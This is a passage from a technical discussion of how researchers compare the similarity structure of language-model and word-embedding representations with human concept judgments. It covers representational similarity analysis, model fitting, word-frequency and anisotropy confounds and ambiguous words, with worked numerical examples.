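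Odd-one-out tasks avoid rating scales. A person sees three items and picks the one least like the others, which implies that the remaining two are the most similar pair. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) used all 9,880 triplets of 40 German nouns. Each pair of nouns appears in 38 triplets, and its similarity is the share of those in which the participant picked the third noun as the odd one out. In a common variant, people choose which of two items is more similar to a third.

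THINGS, a widely used collection of object photographs, covers 1,854 objects, which form over a billion triplets, too many to test them all. Researchers collected 4.7 million judgments and fitted an embedding to them, so that the objects' positions predict people's choices. Individual answers are noisy, and people who judge the same triplet agree only about two-thirds of the time (Avitan and Golan, 2025, *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*).

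Researchers can derive similarities from feature lists like those that Rosch and Mervis collected. They count how many people list each attribute, such as "has wings" for a swan, and calculate the cosine between two items' counts. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* compares the similarities from two such collections over 415 shared items and reports a correlation of 0.62. A model whose similarities had the same correlation with one collection would match it as well as a second group of people did.

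### Representational similarity analysis

A model's embeddings may have thousands of dimensions, while people's judgments come as choices or ratings, so researchers can't compare the two directly. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances instead. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe it as a way to compare models, brain activity and behaviour. It has four steps:

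1. Record how dissimilar people find every pair of items.
2. Calculate the distance between the model's embeddings for the same pairs, for instance as one minus the cosine.
3. Put the two sets of distances in matching order, counting each pair once.
4. Correlate them, usually by rank.

Here is an invented example with three birds and a tool.

| Pair | People's dissimilarity | Model's distance | People's rank | Model's rank |
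|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin, crow | 2 | 0.40 | 1 | 3 |
| crow, penguin | 4 | 0.30 | 2 | 2 |
| robin, penguin | 5 | 0.20 | 3 | 1 |
| crow, hammer | 8 | 0.70 | 4 | 4 |
| penguin, hammer | 9 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| robin, hammer | 10 | 0.90 | 6 | 6 |

With n pairs and a difference d between the two ranks of each pair, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ is 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. The correlation is this high even though the model reverses the human order of the three bird pairs, putting the robin closest to the penguin. Over those pairs alone, the correlation is −1. If the model also reversed the order of the three hammer pairs, the overall correlation would still be 0.54, although the model would then match people only in separating the hammer from the birds.

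The same thing happens in larger sets. Suppose people find every pair from the same category more similar than any pair from different categories. If a model separates the categories perfectly but otherwise orders the pairs at random, its expected correlation is about 3p(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs that come from the same category. The correlation is 0.75 for two large categories of equal size, where p is about a half, but only 0.27 for ten such categories. A high score is therefore least informative when the items come from two very different categories.

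*Free recall of semantically related words reveals similarity structure* uses people's recall of word lists to estimate how similar the words are. When the lists presented words category by category, these estimates correlated with word2vec's similarities at 0.80 overall, but at only 0.34 within categories and −0.13 between them. When the words came in random order, the overall correlation fell to 0.59, while the correlation within categories was slightly higher, at 0.39. Presenting the words by category apparently raised the overall correlation by making people recall them in groups.

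Some models agree with people about differences between items in the same category. In *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, the items were humans, animals, natural objects and man-made objects. GPT-5.2's correlation with people was 0.81 for pairs from the same category and 0.50 for pairs from different ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's were 0.86 and 0.61. GloVe's static embeddings reached 0.80 within categories, so a high within-category correlation doesn't require a modern language model.

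RSA also can't identify the features that produce a set of distances. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on pictures that each contained one added pixel whose position indicated the category. The positions followed the hierarchy of categories, so the pixels for faces were closer to those for bodies than to those for inanimate objects. The network learned to rely on the pixel and failed on pictures without it. Even so, its distances matched those in human visual cortex as well as a normally trained network's did. When the researchers put the pixels in random positions, the match was much weaker.

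Researchers judge RSA scores against a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could get given how much people differ. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) describes the usual calculation. Correlating each person's distances with the average over everyone gives an upper bound, because the average includes that person, and leaving that person out gives a lower bound. Comparing a model's score with the ceiling shows how much of the possible agreement it reaches, but a model can get close to the ceiling by separating broad categories if those dominate people's judgments.

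### Do different tasks give the same similarities?

If people have a stable store of concepts, the similarities they report should not depend much on the task. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this with feature lists, triplet judgments and pairwise ratings of 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. The feature lists came from an earlier Belgian study, in which 1,003 Dutch speakers listed attributes and four raters checked which applied to each item. For the other two tasks, 18 people in the United States answered 200 triplet questions each, and ten people rated all 435 pairs.

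The researchers turned each set of answers into a three-dimensional map of the 30 items. They compared maps using a squared Procrustes correlation, which is 1 when one map can be rotated and rescaled to fit the other exactly. The human maps agreed closely, with correlations of 0.96 between feature lists and triplets, 0.84 between feature lists and ratings, and 0.72 between triplets and ratings. The researchers then gave the same tasks to GPT-3, a model from 2020, and compared its maps with the human ones.

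| GPT-3's task | Human feature lists | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

GPT-3's ratings also poorly matched its own answers on the other two tasks, at less than 0.5. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the model may lack a common "core" of concepts behind its answers, because it represents each word differently depending on the context.

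Most of this inconsistency comes from the ratings. GPT-3's feature lists and triplets agreed at 0.72, the same as the lowest human figure, so the model may just have been bad at using a seven-point scale. The human stability of 0.96 is also less impressive than it looks. In almost half of the pairs, both items come from the same category, and the human maps separate reptiles from tools much more clearly than they separate items within either group. The researchers acknowledge that a larger and more varied set of concepts might give different results.

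People can also be less consistent than models. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people and models rated emotional scenarios on 17 dimensions and judged which dimensions distinguish one emotion from another. People's direct judgments were unrelated to the differences in their own ratings, and every model tested was more consistent than people. The contrast between stable human concepts and unstable model concepts therefore doesn't hold for all concepts, and may not hold for newer models.

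### Neurons and embeddings

A poor correlation may result from how researchers read a model's representation. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, looked for individual units in the network, or neurons, that respond to a concept. For each word they had another language model write sentences containing it. They then tested how well each neuron's activity distinguished 400 of these sentences from 1,000 sentences about other words. Neurons that scored above 0.5 counted as experts for the word. (A neuron that responded at random would score about 0.29 with this mix of sentences.)

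Two words count as similar if they share many experts. The researchers compared this overlap with human ratings of 1,000 word pairs, using three sizes of the open model Pythia.

| | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Expert neurons, 70 million parameters | 0.70 |
| Expert neurons, 1 billion parameters | 0.77 |
| Expert neurons, 12 billion parameters | 0.79 |
| Final-layer embeddings, best result | 0.25 |
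| Agreement between people | 0.84 |

The expert neurons' scores are close to human agreement, but the comparison with embeddings is uneven. The experts for each word come from hundreds of sentences, while its embedding comes from the word alone and is taken from the final layer, which a model like Pythia uses to predict the next token. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that experts do better because they separate a word's senses. The sentences alone could also do this, since "bat" in a story about a cave almost certainly means the animal. Averaging the word's embeddings over the same sentences would show how much of the gain comes from the neurons.

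The researchers also found signs of a hierarchy. In the largest model, 42% of the experts that *dog*, *cat*, *horse* and *cheetah* all shared were also experts for *animal*. Across ten such domains, the figure ranged from 32% to 76%, compared with less than 15% in the control comparisons. The sentences may have contributed to this overlap too, because text about dogs and horses often includes the word *animal*.

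### Which models match people best?

A model doesn't have to be large for its vectors to match human similarity judgments well. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 open models on 2,539 word triplets. People chose which of two words was more similar to a third, and a model's choice was the word whose vector was closer to the third word's. Using each model's best layer, the top models agreed with the majority of people 82% of the time, as often as the average person did. One of these models had only 450 million parameters.

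Llama-3.2-1B's vectors matched people's similarity judgments 80% of the time, but its written answers matched only 48% of the time, about as often as guessing would. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, both figures were 82%. Small models thus seem to contain similarity information that they don't use when answering. For typicality, by contrast, the written answers matched people better than the vectors did.

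Matching the majority is also an incomplete test. How strongly a model's vectors favoured one word correlated only weakly (below 0.4) with how much people agreed. Some mismatches are reasonable. When asked whether *rat* or *meow* is closer in meaning to *cat*, most people chose *meow*, while the vectors of every model without further training favoured *rat*, as a taxonomist would.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes a model resemble people. The researchers gave each of 77 open models 35,000 triplet questions about 128 THINGS objects, built a 30-dimensional embedding from each model's answers, and compared it with the human embedding. Larger models scored higher, but size had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for other properties. The strongest predictor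 was instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, with a coefficient of 0.13 on a score whose maximum is 1. Wider internal layers and the ability to process longer texts also predicted higher scores.

Instruction tuning might help only because tuned models are better at answering questions in the required form. Linhardt and colleagues' results suggest that it also changes the vectors, at least in some models. Tuning mostly helped models that had started behind the others. The best layer of Qwen-2.5-7B went from 66% to 79%, while Llama-3.1-8B started at 81% and gained only one point.

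More capable models also don't always match human similarity judgments better. Studdiford and colleagues found that scores on general benchmarks correlated with how well models matched people, at up to 0.74, but several open models matched people better than GPT-5.4 did. FastText, which produces static word embeddings, did notably well despite being far smaller than any of the language models. In the study by Iaia and colleagues, correlations with people's odd-one-out choices were 0.51 for fastText and 0.53 for word2vec, compared with 0.37 for the static embeddings of BERT-large and 0.14 for those of GPT-2.

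Iaia and colleagues also found that much of the match depended on concreteness, which is how closely a word relates to sensory experience. When they removed the part of each embedding that a linear model could predict from concreteness, the correlations fell by an average of 20.6%. Removing word frequency, length or spelling had much smaller effects. They had chosen the nouns to vary in concreteness, so its influence may be smaller in an ordinary sample of words.

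### Senses and movement

A single similarity score also doesn't show which properties a model gets right. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales were non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six concerned the senses, and five concerned actions with parts of the body, such as how much people experience a flower by moving the torso. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini each rated the words four times.

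The researchers first tested whether a model's ratings resembled an individual person's less than another person's did. They found no evidence that the model did worse in 16 of 28 combinations of model and scale for the non-sensorimotor scales, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for movement. These six cases for the senses and movement all came from GPT-4.

They then used RSA to compare how all the words were arranged on each group of scales. For the two OpenAI models, the average correlation with individual people was only about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensorimotor scales, but about 0.21 lower on the motor scales. For the two Google models, it was between 0.2 and 0.25 lower on both the sensory and motor scales. The overall decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor scales therefore combines two patterns.

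Xu and colleagues suggest that the scores on movement may be low either because people rarely write about how their bodies move or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body. The second explanation would matter for philosophical arguments about whether concepts require experience, but the scores are consistent with both.

Training on images may help, since GPT-4 and Gemini, which learned from pictures as well as text, improved most over their text-only predecessors on scales related to vision. How strongly a scale was related to vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26% in Gemini's. But the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways. Studdiford and colleagues, who had few image-trained models to test, found that these models matched people's similarity judgments slightly worse when other properties were held constant. The two results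 are compatible, since pictures could teach a model how visual a word is without improving its overall sense of which objects are alike.

### Fitting a model to human choices

So far the comparisons have mostly used a model's distances as they are. In a more flexible approach, researchers first adjust the representation to predict human choices. If x is an item's embedding, they multiply it by a matrix W and define the similarity of items a and b as

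s(a, b) = (xₐW) · (x_bW)

The predicted probability that a person picks a as the odd one out is then

P(a) = exp(s(b, c)) / (exp(s(a, b)) + exp(s(a, c)) + exp(s(b, c)))

apart from a constant that sets how random the choices are. Training finds the W that best predicts a large set of human answers. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions allows a million adjustable weights.

There are good reasons to reweight a model's features to fit human judgments. A model may represent every property that people use but give some of them the wrong weight. Avitan and Golan point out that even a model that processes images much as people do is unlikely to have exactly the right weights without fitting. People also differ, so no single set of weights would suit everyone. And if the aim is only to predict choices, it doesn't matter whether the model's original distances were right.

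Fitting causes a problem when researchers use the fitted scores to decide which model is most like people. Suppose that people judge animals by ferocity and size, and give ferocity three times the weight. Model A uses the same weights, while model B weights the two equally. A predicts people's judgments better until fitting triples B's weight on ferocity. The two models then make identical predictions, so noise determines which one scores higher in an experiment.

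*Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics* reports that a simple model containing only category labels almost fully explained people's similarity judgments of objects once its weights were fitted. The labels did not distinguish between objects in the same category, except through any narrower categories the researchers had included.

Avitan and Golan measured how often fitting leads researchers to pick the wrong model. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human answers from THINGS. They then used each fitted model to generate artificial answers about as random as people's. For each set of artificial answers, they fitted all 20 original models again and checked which one best predicted answers about new images. If the method works, the best predictor should be the model that generated the answers.

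With a few thousand training triplets, the model that had generated the data ranked first less than 20% of the time. The figure was below 50% with 100,000 triplets and still below 80% with 4.2 million, compared with 5% for guessing. The test used new images, so the fitted models had not just memorised the training answers. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights didn't make the right one easier to identify. One version of CLIP repeatedly ranked first on data that other models had generated, and the models whose distances changed most during fitting were often the hardest to identify.

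Restricting W made the right model easier to identify but made predictions less accurate. Avitan and Golan therefore recommend running such simulations before interpreting a ranking, and choosing test images on which the models disagree. Their simulations covered only vision models and one task, so the error rate for language models could differ. Real experiments are harder in one respect, because human perception generates the answers and is not one of the candidate models.

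## Word frequency

Like fitting, word frequency can make a model match people for the wrong reason, because embeddings also reflect how common each word is. If the birds on a list are common words and the fruits are rare ones, a clustering algorithm can separate the two without using anything the model has learned about birds or fruit. Iaia and colleagues found that removing the effect of frequency made little difference to the match for their 40 nouns, but frequency has larger effects in other data.

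### Length and direction

Researchers often compare word vectors by cosine because it ignores length, which depends on word frequency. In *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, Wilson and Schakel (2015) edited a Wikipedia corpus of 482 million words before training word2vec on it, to isolate the effect of frequency on learned embeddings. They replaced about half the occurrences of *squad* with an invented word, SQUAD_1, a quarter with SQUAD_2, an eighth with SQUAD_3, and so on. The invented words appear in the same kinds of context and differ only in frequency, so their vectors should be almost identical if frequency doesn't matter.

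The more frequent versions had longer vectors. The direction of the vectors also shifted steadily from the most common version to the rarest, so cosine removes only part of the effect of frequency.

In ordinary text, common words also tend to appear in more varied contexts, which shortens their vectors, whereas frequency alone lengthens them. When Wilson and Schakel scattered a word at random through the text, its vector became shorter as the share of random occurrences grew. Their earlier study of physics abstracts, *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words* (2015), shows both effects. Vector length rose with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell. Among words of similar frequency, those tied to one topic, such as "inflation" in cosmology, had the longest vectors.

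The length of a word's vector also reflects some of its meaning. In *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022) found that the squared length of a word2vec vector reflects how much the word's typical neighbours differ from the words of the text as a whole. This held after they removed the influence of frequency. But the pattern depends on the training method. According to *Zipfian Whitening* (2024), methods that account for unequal word frequencies give longer vectors to informative words, while methods that treat all words as equally likely give longer vectors to words like "the".

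### Embeddings trained on shuffled text

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) tested whether frequency alone can make words look similar. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, they shuffled all the words in English Wikipedia, which preserved each word's frequency but removed its context, and then trained word2vec, GloVe and FastText on the shuffled text. If embeddings reflected only meaning, every pair of words should have been equally similar on average.

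Instead, words that occurred more than about 10,000 times had similar vectors, and similarity dropped for other combinations of frequencies. Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of settings the researchers tried, and also when they used straight-line distance instead of cosine. In the word2vec vectors, the two directions with the most variation closely followed frequency. K-means is most sensitive to directions with a lot of variation, so it would tend to group such words by how common they are.

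Shuffling exaggerates the problem because it leaves only frequency to learn. But GloVe showed a similar pattern when trained on normal text. Words in the same frequency range had moderate to high similarity on average, while very common words had low similarity to very rare ones.

Valentini and colleagues also changed the frequency of a single word while leaving the text meaningful. They measured gender associations in a common way, by comparing how close each word was to *she* and to *he*. They deleted sentences containing *he* until the word had fallen from about 12 million occurrences to 10,000. The remaining sentences used *he* as before, but with GloVe, *war* and *battle* now appeared to be associated with women, even more strongly than *hostess*.

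The same problem could affect typicality scores. The cosine between an item and its category name, such as *robin* and *bird*, may depend partly on how common the category name is. When researchers pool several categories in one correlation, as Shani and colleagues appear to have done, differences in frequency between the category names would then add noise unrelated to typicality.

### Anisotropy

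A language model's embeddings are often anisotropic, meaning that they are concentrated in a few directions instead of spread out evenly. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) gives the average cosine between two input embeddings as 0.32 in RoBERTa-large and 0.30 in one version of BERT-large. The average for random vectors would be 0.

Much of this crowding can come from a single vector that all the words share, which shifts the whole set away from the origin. Suppose that each word's embedding is the sum of this shared vector and a part of its own, perpendicular to the shared one. If the shared vector accounts for a fraction p of every embedding's squared length, and s is the cosine between two words' own parts, the cosine between the full embeddings is

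cosine = p + (1 − p)s

With p = 0.32, two unrelated words have a cosine of 0.32 instead of 0. This is harmless if p is the same for every word, because it doesn't change which pairs are most similar. But suppose p is 0.5 for words in one frequency range and 0.2 for words in another. Two unrelated words in the first range then have a cosine of 0.5, which is higher than the 0.44 for two related words with s = 0.3 in the second. K-means on the original vectors avoids this, because adding the same vector to every word doesn't change the distances between them.

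One cause of the shift is Adam, a widely used training algorithm. At a model's output, each training example pushes the correct token's vector one way and the other tokens' vectors the opposite way, and these pushes add up to zero. Adam rescales the pushes according to each vector's history, making updates for rare words larger relative to those for common words. The pushes then no longer cancel, so the average vector drifts. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) identifies this rescaling as a cause of anisotropy.

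*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) points out that the drift by itself doesn't affect predictions if the output embeddings are separate from the input embeddings and training doesn't penalise large weights. Adding the same vector to every output embedding raises or lowers every token's score by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. Cosines between output embeddings can therefore reflect drift that has no effect on the model's predictions.

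Other traces of frequency are useful to the model. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found a single direction in the output embeddings of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models that encodes how common each token is. If a model's final vector pointed only in this direction, with the right length, the model would give each token a probability close to its frequency in ordinary text, which is a sensible guess when the context gives few clues. The final vector's component along this direction was large at the start of a passage and shrank as the model read more coherent text, but it stayed large when the researchers shuffled the tokens.

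The frequency direction is absent before training and emerges early in it. In every model that Liu and colleagues examined, the two directions along which the output embeddings varied most also reflected frequency. Clusters of output embeddings therefore probably group tokens partly by how common they are. Contextual embeddings from the final layer could have a related problem, because a short sentence like "This is a robin" gives the model little context, so the vectors for all the items may share a large component along the frequency direction.

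### How frequency shapes embeddings during training

Language models seem to keep adjusting their embeddings for word frequency long after they stop learning about meaning. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) applied representational similarity analysis to 339 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B. The match between the input embeddings and human similarity ratings levelled off after about 15% of training. The match with frequency rank, where words count as similar if they are about equally common, rose gradually throughout training.

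The researchers also compared the words' arrangement after training with their random arrangement before it. They divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency, and only the top 100 had lost all trace of their random starting positions. Most names of birds and fruits are rarer than these 1,000 words, so some of the distances between them may be left over from the random start. Papadimitriou and Prince caution that they can't fully separate frequency from other properties, since the most common words are mostly grammatical ones such as "the" and "of".

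In some models, the embeddings of rare tokens also shift more than those of common tokens later in training. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each token's static embedding strayed from its average position across saved checkpoints, excluding the earliest ones. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, common tokens strayed less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. In two EuroBERT models, the correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1. The paper suggests that EuroBERT differs because of its training task and its language-balanced training data.

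### Common words in context

A common word can have a stable static embedding and still have widely scattered contextual embeddings. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) took ten occurrences of each of 500 words from Wikipedia and found the smallest sphere containing each word's ten BERT embeddings. More frequent words tended to have larger spheres, with a correlation of 0.63 between the radius and the logarithm of the word's frequency.

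The researchers also trained classifiers to recognise a word from one of its contextual embeddings. Each classifier had to distinguish 1,000 words after seeing a single example of each. The classifiers misidentified only 3% of occurrences of words that appeared between 100 and 1,000 times in BERT's training data, but 40% for words that appeared more than 10 million times. The second group consists mostly of grammatical words, so the error rate would probably be much lower for a common noun such as *apple*.

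Cosines are less reliable when a word's embeddings are widely spread, as a simplified case in two dimensions shows. Suppose that the embeddings fill a circle of radius r, centred a distance d from the origin. The circle covers an angle of 2 arcsin(r/d) as seen from the origin. If r/d is 0.3, the angle is 35 degrees, and the cosine between any two of the word's embeddings is at least 0.82. If r/d is 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees, and the cosine can be as low as 0.5, even between two uses with the same meaning.

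Zhou and colleagues compared cosines with human ratings of how similar two words are in given sentences. They used a regression to convert the cosines to the 0-to-10 human scale. For "alcohol" and "chemistry", which have small spheres, the cosine predicted a rating of 5.8, but people gave 3.6. For "eliminate" and "out", which have large spheres, it predicted 0.76, but people gave 4.4.

Across the whole dataset, larger spheres were associated with predictions that were too low. The correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.42 and was highest for the word pairs that people found most similar, where spread explains only about 18% of the variation in the errors. The correlations with frequency were weaker, between 0.10 and 0.20, so frequency only partly explains why some words have unreliable cosines.

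Frequency can also make a category look tighter than it is. The spheres for the names of African countries had an average radius 85% as large as that of the spheres for North American countries, and BERT represented North American and European countries as more distinct from one another than African or South American ones. An analyst might take the compact group of African names for a well-defined concept, when it may just mean that BERT was trained on less text about each country.

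A follow-up by Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, used 5,423 pairs of sentences containing the same word. Experts had judged whether the word had the same meaning in both. The researchers also classified the word as having the same meaning if the cosine between its two embeddings exceeded 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training data. Among the 10% of pairs with the most common words, the experts judged 54% to have the same meaning, but only 25% exceeded the cosine threshold. Common words also tend to have more senses, but frequency still lowered the cosines after the researchers controlled for the number of senses.

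Common words therefore look too different in BERT's contextual embeddings, but too similar in the static embeddings that Valentini and colleagues studied. A correction that works for one kind of embedding could make the other worse. Zhou and colleagues also tried adding frequency to a linear model that predicted human ratings from cosines, but this only raised the share of variation explained from 44.3% to 44.6%. Either frequency's effect isn't linear, or it is small outside the most common words. If it is small, frequency would have little effect on studies of birds and fruit.

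### Familiar items and typicality

Frequency can also influence the human data. Vemuri and colleagues measure an item's typicality by the number of people who name it, which favours common words. A model whose similarities follow frequency could therefore match their data without representing typicality. People may also rate a familiar item as more typical because they know more about it and can think of more ways it resembles other members of its category.

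But word frequency can't fully explain typicality. *Chicken* is a more common word than *robin*, yet people consider a robin the better example of a bird. *Relationships among Goodness-of-Example, Category Norms, and Word Frequency* (Mervis, Catlin and Rosch, 1976) found that typicality ratings correlated with how often people named an item when asked for members of its category, but not with how common the word was in print.

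*Ideals, Central Tendency, and Frequency of Instantiation as Determinants of Graded Structure in Categories* (Barsalou, 1985) helps explain the difference. Typicality depends less on how familiar an item is in general than on how often people encounter it as a member of the category. People encounter chickens mostly as food, which does little to make a chicken a typical bird. Chickens are also less typical on Rosch and Mervis's account of shared attributes, since they lack some features that many birds have, such as living in trees and flying well.

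Overall word frequency is therefore a poor substitute for typicality, but it is still worth controlling for, especially when human typicality is measured by how often people name an item.

### A good score from frequency alone

An example illustrates how easily word frequency can produce a match with human categories. The invented numbers below show how many times each word occurs in 10 million words of text.

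| Bird | Occurrences | Fruit | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| chicken | 1,000 | guava | 20 |
| duck | 500 | quince | 10 |
| eagle | 400 | lychee | 8 |
| owl | 250 | damson | 4 |
| heron | 20 | kumquat | 3 |

Suppose a model represents each word only by the logarithm of its frequency. K-means with two clusters puts *chicken*, *duck*, *eagle* and *owl* in one cluster and the other six words in the second. Nine of the ten words are in the right cluster, so purity is 0.90. Of the 45 pairs of words, 21 share a cluster, 20 share a category and 16 share both, which gives an ARI of 0.60. Correcting for chance doesn't remove the agreement between frequency and category, because that agreement is real, even though it has nothing to do with knowing what a bird is.

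The result is very different when each category has two common and two rare words, such as *chicken*, *duck*, *heron* and *kestrel* for the birds and *apple*, *orange*, *guava* and *quince* for the fruit. Clustering by frequency puts the four common words in one cluster and the four rare words in the other, so each cluster is half birds and half fruit, and the ARI is −0.17. If a model's embeddings produced the right categories on this list, frequency could not be the reason.

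### Controlling for frequency

The second list is an example of matching, the most direct control. The researcher chooses items so that every category has the same mix of common and rare words. Balancing only the list as a whole isn't enough, because the common words could still be mostly birds. The main drawback of matching is that it can force the researcher to leave out important members of a category or include obscure ones.

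When the list already exists, researchers can sort the words into frequency bands and score each band separately, much as Zhou and colleagues compared cosines with expert judgments in ten bands. A model that has learned the categories should separate birds from fruit among both the common words and the rare ones. This works only if each band contains several categories. In the ten-word list above, all the words that occur at least 250 times are birds, so no analysis of that list could fully separate frequency from category.

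A frequency-only baseline requires no new items. The researcher clusters the words by log frequency, as in the example, and reports the score next to the model's. If frequency gets an AMI of 0.30, a model's score of 0.35 is much less impressive than it would seem without the baseline. For representational similarity analysis, the researcher can similarly compare the human judgments with Papadimitriou and Prince's frequency-rank distances in place of the model's distances.

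A single frequency value per word may be too weak a baseline, because embeddings can encode frequency along several directions. Embeddings trained on shuffled text are a stronger test, since they include the frequency effects that the training method itself produces. Training them is practical for word2vec but very expensive for a large language model. An untrained model can't replace them, because the frequency direction that Liu and colleagues found appears only with training.

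For correlations, such as those with typicality ratings, researchers can use a partial correlation. If m is the model's score, h the human score and f log frequency, the correlation between m and h with frequency held constant is

r(mh·f) = (r(mh) − r(mf) r(hf)) / √((1 − r(mf)²)(1 − r(hf)²))

If a model's typicality scores correlate with people's at 0.40, and both correlate with log frequency at 0.50, the partial correlation controlling for log frequency is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20, half the original.

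The formula removes only linear relationships with frequency, and it leaves some of frequency's influence behind if the counts are inaccurate. Inaccurate counts are likely because many developers don't publish their training data, so researchers have to estimate frequency from other text. The correction can also remove real knowledge about the concepts. For example, people write about chickens more than herons partly because people keep and eat chickens, and knowing this is part of knowing about chickens. It is therefore best to report the correlation both with and without the correction.

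### An early balanced design

In 2005, Almuhareb and Poesio designed a test set balanced by word frequency. They describe it in a later paper, *Finding Attributes in the Web Using a Parser*. It has 402 nouns from 21 WordNet classes, including animals, vehicles, illnesses and feelings. A third of the nouns are very common, a third moderately common and a third rare. The set is also divided into equal thirds by ambiguity.

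The researchers represented each noun by counts of phrases from the web. To find the attributes of a car, for example, they searched for "the ... of the car", which returned words such as *price*. They used a second pattern to find descriptions such as *inexpensive*. When they used both kinds of information to group the nouns into 21 clusters, purity was 0.68.

Earlier experiments with the same nouns showed that frequency and the type of class significantly affected how accurately the nouns clustered. Balancing the set allowed the researchers to measure the effect of frequency but didn't remove it. Rare nouns probably clustered less accurately because they appeared in fewer phrases, so their vectors contained less information.

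Ambiguity had no significant effect, which is surprising given how many meanings some nouns have. The scoring may partly explain this. In the later paper, Almuhareb and Poesio counted a noun with several possible classes as correct if it was grouped with any of them. If they used the same rule in the earlier experiments, ambiguous nouns had more ways to be counted as correct, which could have offset the difficulty of representing several meanings in one vector.

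## Ambiguous words

*Bat* names both an animal and a piece of sports equipment, but a model has only one static embedding for it. When researchers build embeddings from word counts, an ambiguous word's vector is the sum of the counts for its senses. Suppose that *bat* occurs four times near *wings*, always meaning the animal, and six times near *ball*, always meaning the equipment. Its counts for *wings*, *ball* and *juice* are then (4, 6, 0). Suppose also that the average counts are (8, 0, 0) for birds, (0, 0, 8) for fruits and (0, 8, 0) for pieces of sports equipment.

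On a list of birds and fruit, *bat* joins the birds, because it is 7.2 units from them and 10.8 from the fruit. If the list also includes rackets and gloves, *bat* joins those instead, at a distance of only 4.5. Rosch's 1973 list has *bat* as an atypical bird, according to Shani and colleagues. Anyone scoring against that entry would mark the model right when the list has no sports equipment and wrong when it does, although the vector is the same. The right answer comes about for the wrong reason, since most of the word's counts come from sport and the birds are just the nearest group available. The wrong answer reflects a sense that the reference list left out. (Even the list's own answer is debatable, because bats are mammals.)

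### Unrelated meanings and related senses

The two meanings of *bat* are unrelated, as are the meanings of *bank* in "river bank" and "savings bank". Linguists call this homonymy. Other words have related senses, such as *chicken* for the animal and its meat, and linguists often reserve the term polysemy for these.

A word's related senses tend to follow patterns that apply to many words. Haber and Poesio (2021) studied several of these patterns in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*.

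| Pattern | Examples |
|---|---|
| animal, meat | chicken, lamb, pheasant |
| container, contents | glass, bottle, cup |
| food, event | lunch, dinner |
| object, information, organisation | newspaper, magazine |

Each pattern connects different kinds of thing, so a word's senses usually belong to different categories. A pattern also affects many members of a category at once. Unrelated meanings pull words in different directions, such as *bat* towards sport and *crane* towards machinery, but the animal and meat pattern pulls every edible animal towards food. Suppose a reference list has eight foods and eight birds, including *chicken*, *duck*, *turkey* and *goose*. If a model groups these four birds with the foods and gets everything else right, the ARI falls from 1 to 0.21, even though people eat all four.

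### What a count of senses can show

To check whether ambiguity could distort their comparison of models with people, Shani and colleagues counted each item's senses in WordNet. Most items had one or two, but *running* had 52, and *saw* and *block* had 28 each. They left out 141 items that WordNet doesn't contain, equivalent to about 15% of the dataset's 943 different words. They concluded that ambiguity is too rare to explain their findings.

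The count doesn't show this. Shani and colleagues describe items with one or two senses as unambiguous, but two senses are enough to cause the problem. Their example of an ambiguous word is *bat*, for which they give two meanings. It also matters whether a word's senses belong to different categories. A word with ten senses that are all kinds of tool would cause no errors in a test that separates tools from birds. The missing items may matter less, because many are probably phrases, which tend to be less ambiguous than single words.

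A count also ignores how often people use each sense. Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, take this into account with sense entropy,

H = −Σ pₛ log pₛ

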